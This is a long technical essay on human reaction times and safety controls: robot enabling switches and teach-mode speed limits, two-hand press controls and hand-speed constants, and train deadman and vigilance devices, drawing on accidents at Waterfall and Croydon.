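Collins's timer started when the fingers left the touch pad. If the pad had been an enabling switch, the robot would have received its stop signal at that moment, so the reach times are the time a held switch would have saved. The saving is smaller than in Fukaya's trials, perhaps because the hand had only a short distance to move on the pendant and each man had practised 20 times. The timer did not record how long the men took to let go after the robot's error, which a designer of enabling switches would need to know.

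A 1984 Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues came closest to measuring how quickly people let go. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), a longer report on the same project as the reaction-time model, describes it second-hand. Eleven people, most of them male students, pressed a pendant button that should have made the robot rise. The robot moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button, and they had to release the button to stop it. They took 0.53 seconds on average to release it.

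The times varied so much that the average plus two standard deviations, a common allowance for slow responses, was 1.42 seconds, nearly three times the average. The shorter paper by Helander and colleagues reports the same experiment and times, but describes the participants as pushing a stop button. The longer account, which describes a release, is probably correct because it is more detailed and a release fits the mistake that the experiment was imitating.

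A switch takes some time to register even a simple release. In *How Can You Best Measure Reaction Times?*, Brenner and Smeets compared ways of timing people's responses when they lifted a finger on hearing a tone. When the movement was less vigorous, the finger took longer to travel far enough to release a switch. An enabling switch with a millimetre of slack will also stay on for a moment after the hand begins to relax, and for longer if the person lets go gently. A squeeze must overcome the strong spring as well. None of these experiments had the same people release a switch, squeeze it and reach for a stop button in response to the same robot movement, so we cannot tell from them whether clenching stops the robot sooner or later than letting go.

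There are few older experiments on human performance around robots. Beauchamp and Stobbe found only 11 studies when they searched the literature for *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (1995).

Newer work has looked at startle rather than stopping. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, filmed 29 people sitting at a table and answering a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm repeatedly approached them. The arm moved at 0.25 metres per second in some trials and at 0.55 to 1 in others, and stopped 0 to 25 centimetres from the tablet. Two people then reviewed the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as a rapid blink, a jerk of the shoulders or a head pulled back. The first approach, which nobody expected, produced by far the most of these signs.

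Kirschner and colleagues used the results to program a robot that slows down as it gets closer, and tested it on 11 more people. When the arm stopped 15 centimetres or more from the tablet, people were startled in at most 5% of approaches. At 5 centimetres, they were startled in 14 to 19%, depending on who marked the video. When the arm came right up to the tablet, about 4 centimetres from the person's fingertips, the two markers counted startle in 25% and 50% of approaches, although the arm was moving at only 3 centimetres per second. Low speed evidently does not prevent startle at very close range, but the true rate is uncertain because the markers disagreed widely and the group was small.

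Nobody in this experiment held a switch, so it can't show whether startled people clench. But one of the listed signs, freezing, matters for enabling switches. A hand that freezes neither opens nor squeezes, so a three-position switch stays in the middle and the robot keeps moving until the person recovers.

In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked beside a robot arm in virtual reality and reported more surprise and fear as it moved faster. Speed affected what they said about the robot more than it affected their behavior or task performance, so fear ratings are not a good substitute for measured reactions.

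### Where the limit of 250 millimetres per second came from

The 1986 American robot standard set the maximum slow speed at 25 centimetres per second, and ISO proposed the same figure. Helander and colleagues called this limit "clearly arbitrary", and Helander and Karwan add that members of the American standards committees recognised this. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, used about 15 centimetres per second in a draft standard, drawing on industry experience and foreign recommendations.

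Japan's guidance recommended a speed limit of 14 centimetres per second, which Helander and colleagues thought was the only limit that came from an experiment with people. It rests on the release times that Sugimoto and colleagues measured. At that speed, an arm moves 19.8 centimetres in 1.42 seconds. A technician who wants to see the work clearly might have their face 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot, so the arm would stop just short of almost anyone who tried to stop it. At 25 centimetres per second, it would move about 36 centimetres in the same time and hit them. However, 14 centimetres per second was only the default, and the worker could raise the speed to as much as 50.

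Beauchamp reasoned in a similar way from the American results. Assuming that nobody would put their face closer than 20 to 30 centimetres to a robot, Beauchamp recommended a maximum speed of 17 centimetres per second near robots without dead-man switches. The recommendation does not cover robots with them. A held switch might justify the higher speed because the person would not have to reach for a button, but Beauchamp's figure does not establish this.

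Karwowski, Parsaei and colleagues (1992) arrived at a similar range by asking people how safe they felt. In *Estimation of Safe Distance from the Robot Arm*, people chose the closest distance at which they would feel safe monitoring an arm moving at 10 to 50 centimetres per second. At 10, they chose different distances than at higher speeds and felt less danger. Between 20 and 40, their sense of danger hardly changed. Karwowski and colleagues concluded that the safe speed for teaching lay between 10 and 20 centimetres per second and that the limit of 25 centimetres per second should change. Their experiment measured judgment rather than reaction, so it is weaker support for a particular speed limit. It does suggest that people can't be left to adjust their distance for themselves, because an arm at 40 centimetres per second travels twice as far during a given delay as one at 20.

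An earlier experiment by Nagamachi, a Japanese ergonomist, shows the same thing more clearly. Helander and Karwan report that students stood as close as they thought safe to an approaching arm. When the arm moved at 14 centimetres per second, their median distance was 1.3 centimetres, which it would cross in less than a tenth of a second. At 46 centimetres per second, the distance was 19.5 centimetres, which would take about four-tenths of a second. The students stood so much closer to the slow robot that they had less time to react to it than to the fast one. Helander and Karwan caution about Nagamachi's work generally that students in a laboratory may have felt safer than technicians would, but slowing a robot helps less if people respond by moving closer. Fukaya also mentions accidents with very slow machines in which people noticed the movement only once it had caught them.

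The experiments therefore support a limit of 140 to 170 millimetres per second better than one of 250, at least for a person whose face is close to the robot arm. They are small and old, and none tested a modern three-position switch. Kirschner and colleagues nevertheless still describe 250 millimetres per second as the general safety limit for teaching collaborative robots, which work beside people.

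### The switch and the speed limit as one safeguard

The table below shows how far the arm would travel at the Japanese default speed, at the usual limit and at 1.5 metres per second. Each distance is based on a reaction time from these studies plus the controller delay and braking time from the earlier example.

| Reaction time | Basis | Travel at 0.14 m/s | Travel at 0.25 m/s | Travel at 1.5 m/s |
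|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 s | Average of alert men pressing a button at 0.25 m/s (Helander and colleagues) | 7 cm | 13 cm | 77 cm |
| 0.53 s | Average in Sugimoto's 1984 experiment (Helander and Karwan) | 10 cm | 18 cm | 110 cm |
| 0.86 s | Slow response by an older person doing sums (average plus three standard deviations, Fukaya) | 15 cm | 27 cm | 159 cm |
| 1.42 s | Slow response in Sugimoto's 1984 experiment (average plus two standard deviations, Helander and Karwan) | 23 cm | 41 cm | 243 cm |

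At 0.25 metres per second, a robot arm moves less than 30 centimetres further before a slow person reacts than before an alert one does. A technician can allow for that by keeping their head back from the arm. At 1.5 metres per second the extra distance is more than a metre and a half, and nobody could do the close work the switch is meant for from that far away. Fukaya noted that some robots of the time could reach 6 metres per second, too fast even for the younger participants to avoid.

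Low speed is also not enough without a held switch. A slow arm can still crush a person against a fixed object, and it will keep pushing until something makes it stop. The enabling switch lets the technician stop the arm without taking time to reach a button, and the speed limit keeps the arm from moving far during the remaining delay. Neither gives the technician much protection alone, so it makes sense to treat them as a single safeguard.

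Full-speed manual operation can require a hold-to-run button as well as the enabling switch, as in the ABB mode. Holding a second control makes a person less likely to start a fast movement by accident, but it does not make them react faster. They therefore have to be protected by distance, just as the designer of a two-hand press control allows for hand speed when deciding how far away to put the buttons. On the assumptions of the earlier example, a person who holds a switch to supervise a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would have to stay more than 1.2 metres out of its path, or more than 2.4 metres to allow for the slowest reaction in the table.

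## What does a two-hand control guarantee?

An enabling switch protects its holder only if they notice the danger and react in time. A two-hand control on a press does not depend on either, because the operator has to take a hand off a button to reach towards the tool, and releasing the button stops the press. Reaction time, which accounts for most of a robot arm's travel before it stops, therefore does not delay the press from stopping.

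A two-hand control is meant to guarantee that both of the operator's hands are on the buttons while the machine is dangerous. It is most useful where the operator has to reach into the danger zone between the machine's movements. In a mechanical power press, for example, a heavy ram comes down on a die to cut or shape metal. The operator places each piece on the die by hand, presses two palm buttons to bring the ram down, and takes out the finished part. NIOSH's *Injuries and Amputations Resulting from Work with Mechanical Power Presses* (1987) puts the number of amputations among American power press operators at 1,600 to 2,000 a year, about a tenth of all amputations at work.

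The guarantee holds only if nobody can work the buttons without using both hands, and the danger is over before a hand that leaves its button can reach the die. The press must also never start by itself, because the buttons can't protect hands already inside. ISO 13851 deals mainly with the buttons, and ISO 13855 with their distance from the danger.

### Three types of control

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the current edition of ISO 13851, describes three types of two-hand control. ISO confirmed this edition in September 2024. It mainly changed how designers grade the reliability of the control circuit, so the rules about what the operator has to do are largely the same as in the previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2002).

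In all three types, the signal to the machine lasts only while both buttons are down. Type II also requires the operator to release both buttons before a restart. Type III also requires the operator to press the second button within 0.5 seconds of the first. This limit was already in the 2002 edition. Axelent's *New Standards Defining the Basics of Manual Workstations*, a white paper from a machine guard manufacturer, gives the same figure for the 2019 edition and calls type III the most used.

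| Requirement | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons pressed during the same period | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Releasing either button ends the signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against accidental use and defeat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both buttons released before a restart | Depends on the risk | Yes | Yes |
| Second button pressed within 0.5 s of the first | No | No | Yes |

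A designer who chooses type I has to show that the machine doesn't need the last two rules. The International Social Security Association (ISSA) leaflet *Two-hand controls* (2020) calls for a particularly careful risk assessment in that case.

If a worker tapes down the left button, a type I control that lacks the restart rule lets them run the press repeatedly with the right hand alone. With a type II control, the press may run once, because both buttons are down together and the time between pushing them doesn't matter. It will not run again until the worker removes the tape and lets the left button up. With a type III control, the press does not run at all, because the left button went down long before the right one.

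American rules for power presses include a similar safeguard, which engineers call anti-tie-down. According to NIOSH, the operator must push and release both buttons for every cycle, and the press may make only one stroke each time.

Type III has subtypes A, B and C, which have the same requirements for the operator but different ones for the circuit. The 2002 edition required Category 3 for subtype B, which is also the category IDEC recommends for a robot's enabling switch.

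### Keeping elbows and knees off the buttons

The circuit can't distinguish a hand from an elbow. An operator might press one button with the right hand and the other with the right elbow, well within half a second of each other, while the left hand is still in the die. The designer has to prevent this through the shape and position of the buttons.

The ISO standard has separate requirements to prevent someone from operating the control with one hand, the hand and elbow of the same arm, the forearms or elbows, or one hand and another part of the body, such as a knee or hip. An annex sets out a compulsory measurement test for these methods.

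Spacing the buttons apart prevents "bridging", NIOSH's term for covering both buttons with one hand. Jensen and Stobbe (2016) report in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* that off-the-shelf button stations commonly space the buttons 56 centimetres apart. Most adults measure less than that from elbow to fingertip, so they can't work both buttons with one arm.

Shielding keeps broader parts of the body from pressing the button. A common shield is a ring guard, a raised metal collar around the button that stops a forearm, a hip or a falling object from reaching it. Fingers fit inside the collar more easily than palms do, and Jensen and Stobbe note that operators of guarded "palm buttons" often press them with three fingers, a thumb or a knuckle instead.

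Under NIOSH's checklist, the buttons should be arranged so that the only *probable* way to work them is with both hands of one worker. This standard is realistic because no spacing can prevent a colleague from pressing one of the buttons. Surveys are needed to find out how often workers defeat safeguards, since the layout of the controls can't show this.

### The two-hand trip

The two-hand trip, which the operator presses but does not hold, is the nearest industrial equivalent of one-time approval. According to OSHA's *Two-Hand Trips*, employers may use it as a safeguard only on presses with a full-revolution clutch.

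The clutch connects the ram to a heavy flywheel, which a motor keeps spinning. Once a full-revolution clutch engages, it stays engaged until the crankshaft has turned a complete circle, so the operator cannot stop the ram before it has come down and gone back up. A part-revolution clutch can disengage at any point on the ram's way down, so a brake can stop the ram when the operator takes a hand off a button. A two-hand control needs a part-revolution clutch, because letting go would otherwise have no effect.

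With a trip, only distance protects the operator. The buttons must be far enough from the die that the operator can't "beat the ram," OSHA's phrase for reaching the die before it closes. Slower presses need buttons that are further away. NIOSH therefore advised using full-revolution clutches only on presses with short downstrokes or fast cycling rates.

Machine Design's *Inadequate punch press safety measures cost operator her fingers* describes an accident on a press whose palm buttons were too close to the closing parts. The buttons had replaced a foot pedal two years earlier. OSHA officials calculated that they needed to be 115 inches (2.9 metres) from the closing parts, but they were only 15 inches (38 centimetres) away. The press was designed to stop when the operator released either button, but from that distance a hand could reach the closing parts long before they stopped. Nobody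 can load a press by hand from almost three metres away, so palm buttons alone were never a suitable safeguard for this one.

One-time approval is defensible on a fast press because the stroke is short and always the same, and because the person who approved it can't reach the danger until it has passed. But the robot carrying a crate across a workshop moves for thirty seconds. In that time a person can cover 48 metres at 1.6 metres per second, which is the hand speed that American rules assume and about the speed of a brisk walk. Whoever approved the trip would have to stand 48 metres away for distance to protect them as it protects a press operator.

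### How far away the buttons have to be

The distance guards against after-reach, in which the operator reaches into the danger zone just after releasing the start buttons. The usual explanation is that the operator sees a part sitting crookedly on the die and instinctively tries to straighten it.

Jensen and Stobbe derive the safe distance from the requirement that the hand must take longer to arrive than the machine takes to become harmless:

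*time for the hand to arrive > time for the hazard to end*

If the hand moves at a constant speed, its travel time is the distance divided by that speed. Substituting this and rearranging gives:

*safe distance > hand speed × time for the hazard to end*

The hazard time for a two-hand control is the stopping time, counted from the moment a hand leaves its button. For a two-hand trip, it is the longest time the ram can take to come all the way down. The US rule sets the hand speed at 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second.

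A press that takes 0.3 seconds to stop therefore needs its buttons at least 0.48 metres from the die. If the brake wears until stopping takes 0.4 seconds, the buttons should be 0.64 metres away, but they are still at 0.48. So American rules require employers to check the brake periodically and to recheck the distance whenever they fit a new die.

The calculation also fails if someone moves the buttons. OSHA requires the employer to fix the position of a two-hand trip so that only a supervisor or safety engineer can change it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, does not apply to two-hand pendants that a person can carry closer to the danger without tools. A handheld device for confirming a robot's actions would have the same weakness, because its signal does not indicate how far away the user is.

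The current international formula has more terms than the American one. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the general version:

*S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z*

*S* is the separation distance, *K* the approach speed and *T* the response time of the whole system, including the safety circuit and the machine. *D<sub>DS</sub>* allows for how far a person can reach past or through the safeguard before it responds. *Z* allows for factors such as measurement error and a weakening brake. *K* is 2 metres per second for arms and hands and 1.6 for walking. If *S* is more than half a metre at 2 metres per second, the designer may recalculate it with 1.6, but the new distance may not be less than half a metre.

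For a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, the higher speed gives 0.6 metres and the lower one 0.48, so the minimum distance is 0.5 metres before any allowances. Pilz notes that the 2024 edition also changed the formula for two-hand controls, and a designer should take the allowances from that edition.

The allowances can matter more than the choice of speed. The older press formula in ISSA's leaflet adds 250 millimetres for unshielded buttons, which brings the example to 0.73 metres, but it can add nothing for shielded ones. This is probably because someone can press an unshielded button with a wrist or forearm while their fingers are already closer to the die.

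### Can people beat the constant?

The figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from tests that Löbl published in Berlin in 1935. Garnett, Davis and colleagues describe them in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*. Presses at the time had levers instead of buttons. In 79 trials, five men released a lever on a simulated press and moved a hand to a target plate. The fastest reached 1.58 metres per second, which Löbl took to be about the limit for a human hand.

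OSHA gave the number its present importance in the 1970s. OSHA's original press rule banned operators from putting their hands in the die. The agency dropped the ban in 1973, after petitions from the metalworking industry, and added the distance formula in 1974. By 1982 the American press standard had adopted the same formula, with a warning that small parts and fast operators might require a higher speed in the calculation.

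NIOSH began testing the hand-speed constant on a simulated press. In *Investigation of the after-reach hazard in two-hand controlled power press operations*, Pizatella, Etherton and colleagues (1983) had eight male NIOSH employees load wooden blocks into it. Sometimes, at random, a puff of air knocked the block out of place just as a man pressed the buttons, and he reached in to put it back. The men's hands moved at an average of 1.32 metres per second from buttons at shoulder height and 0.94 from buttons at waist height. Some reaches from shoulder height were faster than 1.6 metres per second.

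These averages probably understate how fast the hands moved. The timer started when the men pressed the buttons, so the averages include the time they took to see the block move and let go. That is a fair measure for a two-hand trip, where the ram is already descending while the operator reacts. With a two-hand control, the brake engages only when a hand leaves its button, so a slow reaction gives the operator no extra protection.

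Pizatella and Moll's larger 1987 study had 60 participants, all machine operators, nearly all of whom ran presses at work. Each made four after-reaches from each button height, and the researchers used the fastest of the four. NIOSH's bulletin reports averages of 1.45 metres per second from shoulder height and 1.23 from waist height, both below the constant. But the 12 men aged 20 to 30 averaged 2.18 and 2.09, and the fastest single reach was 3.6 metres per second.

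NIOSH reports that 28% of the subjects exceeded the constant (40% of the men and 12% of the women), while Jensen and Stobbe write that 40% of the operators were not always protected. Both may be right, because NIOSH seems to have counted each person twice, once for each button height. Someone who exceeded the constant from only one height would then count as half a case in NIOSH's percentages, but Jensen and Stobbe's description would include that person among the operators who were not always protected.

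In the earlier example, the buttons were 0.48 metres from a die that took 0.3 seconds to become safe. A hand moving at 2.18 metres per second covers that distance in 0.22 seconds and arrives while the ram is still moving. The table shows the distance the same press would need at other hand speeds, without any allowances.

| Hand speed | Basis | Time to cover 0.48 m | Distance needed for a 0.3 s stop |
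|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | US constant | 0.30 s | 0.48 m |
| 2.18 m/s | Average of men aged 20 to 30, shoulder-height buttons (NIOSH) | 0.22 s | 0.65 m |
| 2.83 m/s | Faster than 95% of young adults, shoulder-height buttons (Garnett and colleagues) | 0.17 s | 0.85 m |
| 3.63 m/s | Fastest reach among 60 operators (NIOSH) | 0.13 s | 1.09 m |

Jensen and Stobbe questioned whether any constant hand speed could be right. Nine male engineering students used the same simulated press with the buttons in three areas, at eight randomly chosen positions in each. Their average hand speed rose with the length of the reach. The hand starts from rest and needs time to accelerate, so on a longer reach it spends a larger share of the time moving fast.

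Moving the buttons back therefore helps less than the general ISO formula implies. By Jensen and Stobbe's equation for waist-height buttons, a reach of 0.4 metres takes about 0.26 seconds and one of 0.6 metres takes about 0.34, so the distance grows by half but the time by less than a third. The average hand speed thus rises with distance, whereas the ISO formula allows a lower speed at longer distances. The equation describes the average for a few young men, so it is not a basis for positioning real buttons.

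The effect of button height is less certain. In the positions that matched NIOSH's, Jensen and Stobbe's students averaged 1.59 metres per second from the upper buttons and 2.24 from the lower ones, whereas NIOSH found higher speeds from the upper buttons. Garnett and colleagues swap Jensen and Stobbe's two averages in their account of earlier research, which makes the experiments appear to agree.

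Their own experiment in 2018 did find that people reached faster from the upper buttons. They tracked the hands of 60 students, half of them women, with motion-capture cameras as the students reached from each height. From the lower buttons, 95% of people would be slower than 1.51 metres per second, so the constant would protect nearly everyone. From the upper buttons, the corresponding speed was 2.83 metres per second, and the constant would protect fewer than one in ten. In the recordings, a hand on the lower button had to move backwards and turn before travelling to the target, while a hand on the upper button dropped straight towards it, which may explain the difference. Unlike NIOSH, they found no significant difference between men and women.

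The students reached after a count of "one-two-three-go", with no moving ram in front of them. Garnett and colleagues acknowledge that people may move more boldly when they can't lose a finger. But a real after-reach is thought to be a reflex, so an operator may not hold back either.

Jensen, in *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation*, reanalysed NIOSH's data using all 240 reaches from each height instead of only each operator's fastest. To cover 95% of them, the constant would have to be 2.14 metres per second for upper buttons and 1.88 for lower ones. By the same figures, 1.6 covers roughly nine reaches in ten. Jensen adds that these percentages cannot be converted into a risk of injury, because nobody knows how many after-reaches to expect in, say, 100,000 cycles.

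Accident records provide only partial evidence about after-reach injuries. OSHA received reports of 876 injuries on hand-activated presses between 1975 and 1983, but the total does not show how many involved an after-reach. In 29 states, young male press operators had 1.91 amputations per 1,000 operators, compared with 1.58 for all other operators. In Ohio, the rates were 4.09 and 1.41. NIOSH considered this consistent with young men reaching in quickly enough to defeat the safeguard, but did not consider it proof, since young men may differ in other ways, such as experience.

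At least for young operators using shoulder-height buttons, the experiments do not support ISO's description of the approach speeds in its 2024 standard as "time tested and proven in practical experience". A two-hand control protects most people against most reaches, but the guarantee holds only if the operator's hand moves no faster than the assumed speed, which many operators can exceed.

### Other people, understanding and strain

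A two-hand control protects only its user, so Axelent recommends that the operator be able to see the whole accessible danger zone and that guards leave an opening just large enough to load parts. Where two people work at one press, OSHA requires a separate two-hand trip for each, and the press cycles only if both use theirs together. Designers could copy this arrangement for a robot action that two people must confirm.

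The buttons also show only where the operator's hands are, not what the operator has checked or understood. In an after-reach, the operator presses both buttons correctly, then notices that the part is crooked and reaches for it. With a two-hand control, this reach at least withdraws the permission, whereas with a two-hand trip the mistaken approval stands until the stroke is over.

Repetition makes each press less likely to reflect a fresh decision. Pizatella and colleagues took 12 cycles a minute as a normal pace for their task, which comes to 5,760 in eight hours without a break. NIOSH also studied machine presses started by a foot switch. In one simulation, accidental presses of the switch rose sharply above 17.5 strokes a minute, and the researchers concluded that operators gradually "lose effective control over their foot movements". Hands may behave differently, and palm buttons require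 both. But if a person must confirm every small movement of a robot, the designer should not assume that later presses are as deliberate as the first.

Pressing palm buttons repeatedly can also injure people. Etherton, in *The Use of Safety Devices and Safety Controls*, reports that some cases of tendon and nerve damage, including carpal tunnel syndrome, have been associated with these buttons. The risk comes from repeated effort with a sharply bent wrist, which some button positions require. Etherton gives no rate for these injuries, but cites a 1982 study in which buttons above shoulder height took 4.7 times as much muscle effort, measured electrically, as lower ones. Several of the eight men in the first NIOSH experiment had tired arms and backs after a half-hour session, and most found the upper buttons more tiring.

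Lower buttons therefore seem better for the operator's body, and in most of the experiments they also slowed the after-reach. Jensen reports that NIOSH's researchers thought a constant of 3 metres per second would be necessary to protect every operator. That would put the buttons so far back that operators would have to lean forward to reach the die on every cycle, and some people with shorter arms could not reach it at all. NIOSH concluded that a single constant safe enough for everyone would make palm buttons practically useless as a safeguard. It advised employers to consider testing individual operators and using more positive protection, such as a fixed barrier, for anyone faster than the constant.

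## Does a held control prove that someone is watching?

A two-hand control at least shows where the operator's hands are, but a control held with one hand or foot shows only that something is pressing it. The person may have collapsed onto it, stopped paying attention without loosening their grip, or wedged it down and walked away. The control sends the same signal in each case, so the machine keeps running.

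Most of the evidence about operators who collapse or stop paying attention comes from railways and tramways, where drivers have long used held controls called deadman devices. The evidence about people deliberately defeating held controls comes from both railways and factories.

### An unconscious driver at Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney in New South Wales (NSW). It accelerated at full power for more than a minute, entered a left-hand curve at about 117 kilometres per hour and overturned. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after leaving the station. A separate public inquiry determined in its 2004 interim report that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to NSW State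 Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*.

The train, a Tangara, had a deadman system for this situation. The driver had to keep either a handle twisted or a foot on a pedal. The pedal worked much like a three-position switch. Pressing it too lightly or too hard cut the power and applied the emergency brakes.

Investigators tested the deadman system after the accident, and it worked correctly. The brakes had stayed off because the weight of the driver's legs was enough to hold the pedal in its middle position.

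To check this explanation, the investigators recruited three police volunteers of the same height and weight as the driver, about 118 kilograms. The volunteers sat in a train simulator and pretended to be unconscious. The tests showed that a driver heavier than 110 kilograms, with both feet forward on the pedal, could hold it in position without meaning to. Someone of the driver's weight could do so with one foot if their legs were crossed, or by catching a knee under the desk or a foot under the heater above the pedal. Volunteers repeated some of the tests in the spare cab of a moving train and got similar results. A limp hand could also keep the handle twisted, but not reliably.

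A leg could do this partly because holding the pedal took much less force than setting it. In measurements on six Tangara systems, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons. Once set, it stayed on until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, about the weight of four to five and a half kilograms. The railway's drawings specified a minimum force for setting the pedal but none for releasing it.

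The slack in IDEC's hand switches is probably less dangerous, because limp fingers tend to fall away from a grip, whereas gravity presses a limp leg onto a pedal. But a technician who collapsed on top of a pendant could still hold the switch down with their body.

A 2010 railway engineering conference paper by Squair and Panicker is the source of the widely repeated figure that 44% of Sydney's train drivers had legs heavy enough to hold the pedal down. This is hard to reconcile with the official tests unless nearly half the drivers weighed more than 110 kilograms. The 44% may refer to a different posture or a lower threshold. The 110-kilogram threshold is better supported, and it is low enough to show that the driver at Waterfall was not a rare exception.

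A stiffer pedal would have caught more collapsed drivers, but it would also have been harder on healthy ones. Sydney drivers were already reporting that the deadman system gave them injuries similar to repetitive strain injury. In Britain, *Driver-Centred Safety Device*, published by the rail regulator ORR, describes a survey of 950 drivers at the train company Southern. They complained that their pedal needed too much force, sat off-centre and had to be pressed at an awkward angle. Southern designed a new pedal from scratch and tested different positions and forces with 20 drivers.

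No single force can solve the problem, because a heavy driver's relaxed leg may press harder than a light driver does on purpose. Lawyers for the Tangara's manufacturer made a similar point to the Waterfall investigators, arguing that any deadman pedal will have limitations.

### Fourteen years of warnings

The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, first heard about the problem in November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service. One of its instructors wrote that the weight of his legs held the pedal down if he put his feet at the front of the plate, and that jamming his feet under the heater did the same. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce this. In 1991 it conceded that legs alone could theoretically hold the pedal, but only if the driver weighed more than 115 kilograms. That estimate was within 5 kilograms of the threshold investigators found twelve years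 later, and the driver at Waterfall weighed more than either figure.

The World Socialist Web Site (2003), reporting on the public inquiry, describes the evidence of an expert called Anderson, who later gave other warnings about the pedal. After examining the brakes of a similar train in 1992, Anderson concluded that the passive weight of a driver's leg could defeat the pedal, and repeated the concern about the Tangara in 1994 and 1999. A railway committee dismissed Anderson's proposal for a backup system because it thought the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. The later tests on a moving train contradicted this, and the committee could have run the same tests itself.

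According to Railway Gazette, three successive safety reports confirmed the instructor's warning, but the head of the inquiry found that managers had filed and forgotten them. Managers also ignored an incident in the neighbouring state of Victoria involving a very similar pedal. In a report on another accident, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) wrote that the weight of the lower leg alone can sometimes keep such a pedal at the right pressure, even if the driver is unconscious.

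Five days after the Waterfall accident, a driver reported that a foot wedged under the heater could override the system. In its documents responding to the report, the State Rail Authority treated this as new information.

Routine testing could not have revealed the fault. Drivers checked the system's basic operation each day, and every 90 days a maintenance worker pressed the pedal with a foot until an indicator light came on. These checks showed that the pedal responded to a working foot, but not whether it would release under a limp one, as it was meant to. The designer of any held control can run a test like the one with the police volunteers before selling the product, using people of different sizes in the postures they are likely to collapse into.

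### Drivers who were conscious but unaware

A held control can fail even if the person holding it hasn't collapsed. Someone who has held a control all morning may keep enough tension in their hand or foot to keep it engaged while daydreaming or briefly asleep.

On 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, reached a sharp curve near the Sandilands stop at 73 kilometres per hour, where the speed limit was 20. It overturned and seven passengers died. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the driver had most likely lost awareness of the driving task for a time, on a stretch of track where he had little to do, and had possibly fallen asleep for a moment. The tram had a safety device that the driver had to keep operating, but it could not detect a loss of awareness.

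In 2019, another tram driver lost awareness at Deansgate-Castlefield, a stop in central Manchester. This time it was a near miss and nobody was hurt, but the driver's device again could not detect the lapse.

Neither these devices nor the pedal at Waterfall malfunctioned. The NSW Ministry of Transport likewise found from the Tangara's documents that its deadman system was never designed to guard against lapses of attention. The driver at Waterfall might also have had such a lapse. He had just returned from five weeks' leave to early-morning shifts, and the investigators thought that even without the medical evidence, there would be strong evidence that fatigue had affected him, possibly with moments of sleep.

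A technician teaching a robot has more to do than a tram driver on an empty stretch of track, which probably keeps them more alert. Someone who only holds a switch while a robot carries out its own plan is more like the tram driver, because most of the time nothing requires a response.

### Vigilance devices

A vigilance device requires the driver to do something new at intervals and applies the brakes if they do not. At Waterfall, the driver's legs could hold a pedal still, but they could not have pressed a button when a light came on. Two-hand controls follow the same principle when they require the operator to release both buttons before each new cycle, because a stationary object can imitate a steady press more easily than a change.

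The NSW Ministry of Transport describes a typical cycle in which the device waits, shows a warning light, sounds an alarm and finally applies the brakes. In a task-linked system, ordinary driving actions also count as responses, so a driver who is busy with the controls gets fewer prompts. In a speed-sensitive system, the timing depends on the train's speed. Only systems with both features could complete the cycle in under 60 seconds.

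The Tangara had no vigilance device, although several other trains in the state did. At Waterfall, the train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied, which was probably the driver's last action. A study for the public inquiry concluded that a device like the one on the state's intercity trains would have applied the brakes in time to prevent the accident. The train was travelling at 117 kilometres per hour and the speed needed to overturn it was about 110, so the brakes only had to slow it by about 10 kilometres per hour.

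But the investigators warned that on another stretch of track, a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than the shortest vigilance cycle, so they did not consider the device a completely reliable substitute or backup for a deadman system. If a driver collapses just after responding to a prompt, no one controls the train for the whole of the next cycle.

A 2017 collision in Melbourne illustrates this weakness. The vigilance system would have taken at least 30 seconds to act, which was too long to help. A vehicle moving at 60 kilometres per hour covers half a kilometre in that time.

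The ATSB doubted that vigilance devices would work as well on city lines as elsewhere, because traffic is heavy, gaps between trains are short and drivers have a high workload. If the next train is less than a minute ahead, a device with a one-minute cycle may not act until after a collision. The prompts also add to the driver's workload.

Designers can shorten the cycle, but then the driver has to respond more often. With a prompt every 60 seconds, and if other actions don't reset the timer, a driver would respond 480 times in eight hours. More prompts make it more likely that the driver will answer out of habit, as NIOSH's foot-switch experiments suggest. A habitual response to a light is still evidence that the driver is conscious, but it is weak evidence that they are watching the track.

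The timing is much tighter for someone close to a robot. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second covers half a metre in two seconds. To protect a technician standing that far away, the vigilance device's whole cycle and the arm's stop would have to fit within those two seconds. The technician would have to respond more than 14,000 times in an eight-hour day, which would leave little time for other work. A vigilance device could be more useful for a supervisor who stands well away from a slow mobile robot, where a lapse of half a minute may do no harm.

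The standards treat vigilance devices as an addition to held controls. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) permits several arrangements. One combines a deadman control with a train stop, which brakes a train that passes a red signal. Another adds a task-linked vigilance system to both. The train must not be able to start unless this system is working, and the emergency brakes must come on if its signals arrive in the wrong order.

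### What the London tramway fitted

After Sandilands, the tramway in Croydon fitted a camera in the cab that tracks the driver's eyes and head for signs of sleepiness or distraction. If the system detects them, it sounds an alarm and shakes the seat. Unlike a vigilance device, it doesn't have to wait for the next prompt, and an alert driver doesn't have to do anything extra.

Eye tracking is better evidence of attention than a pressed pedal, but it is still indirect. The camera can register that the driver's eyes are open and pointing forward. A driver can look straight at a curve while thinking about something else or mistaking it for another curve. The warning also has to bring the driver back to the task in time to brake.

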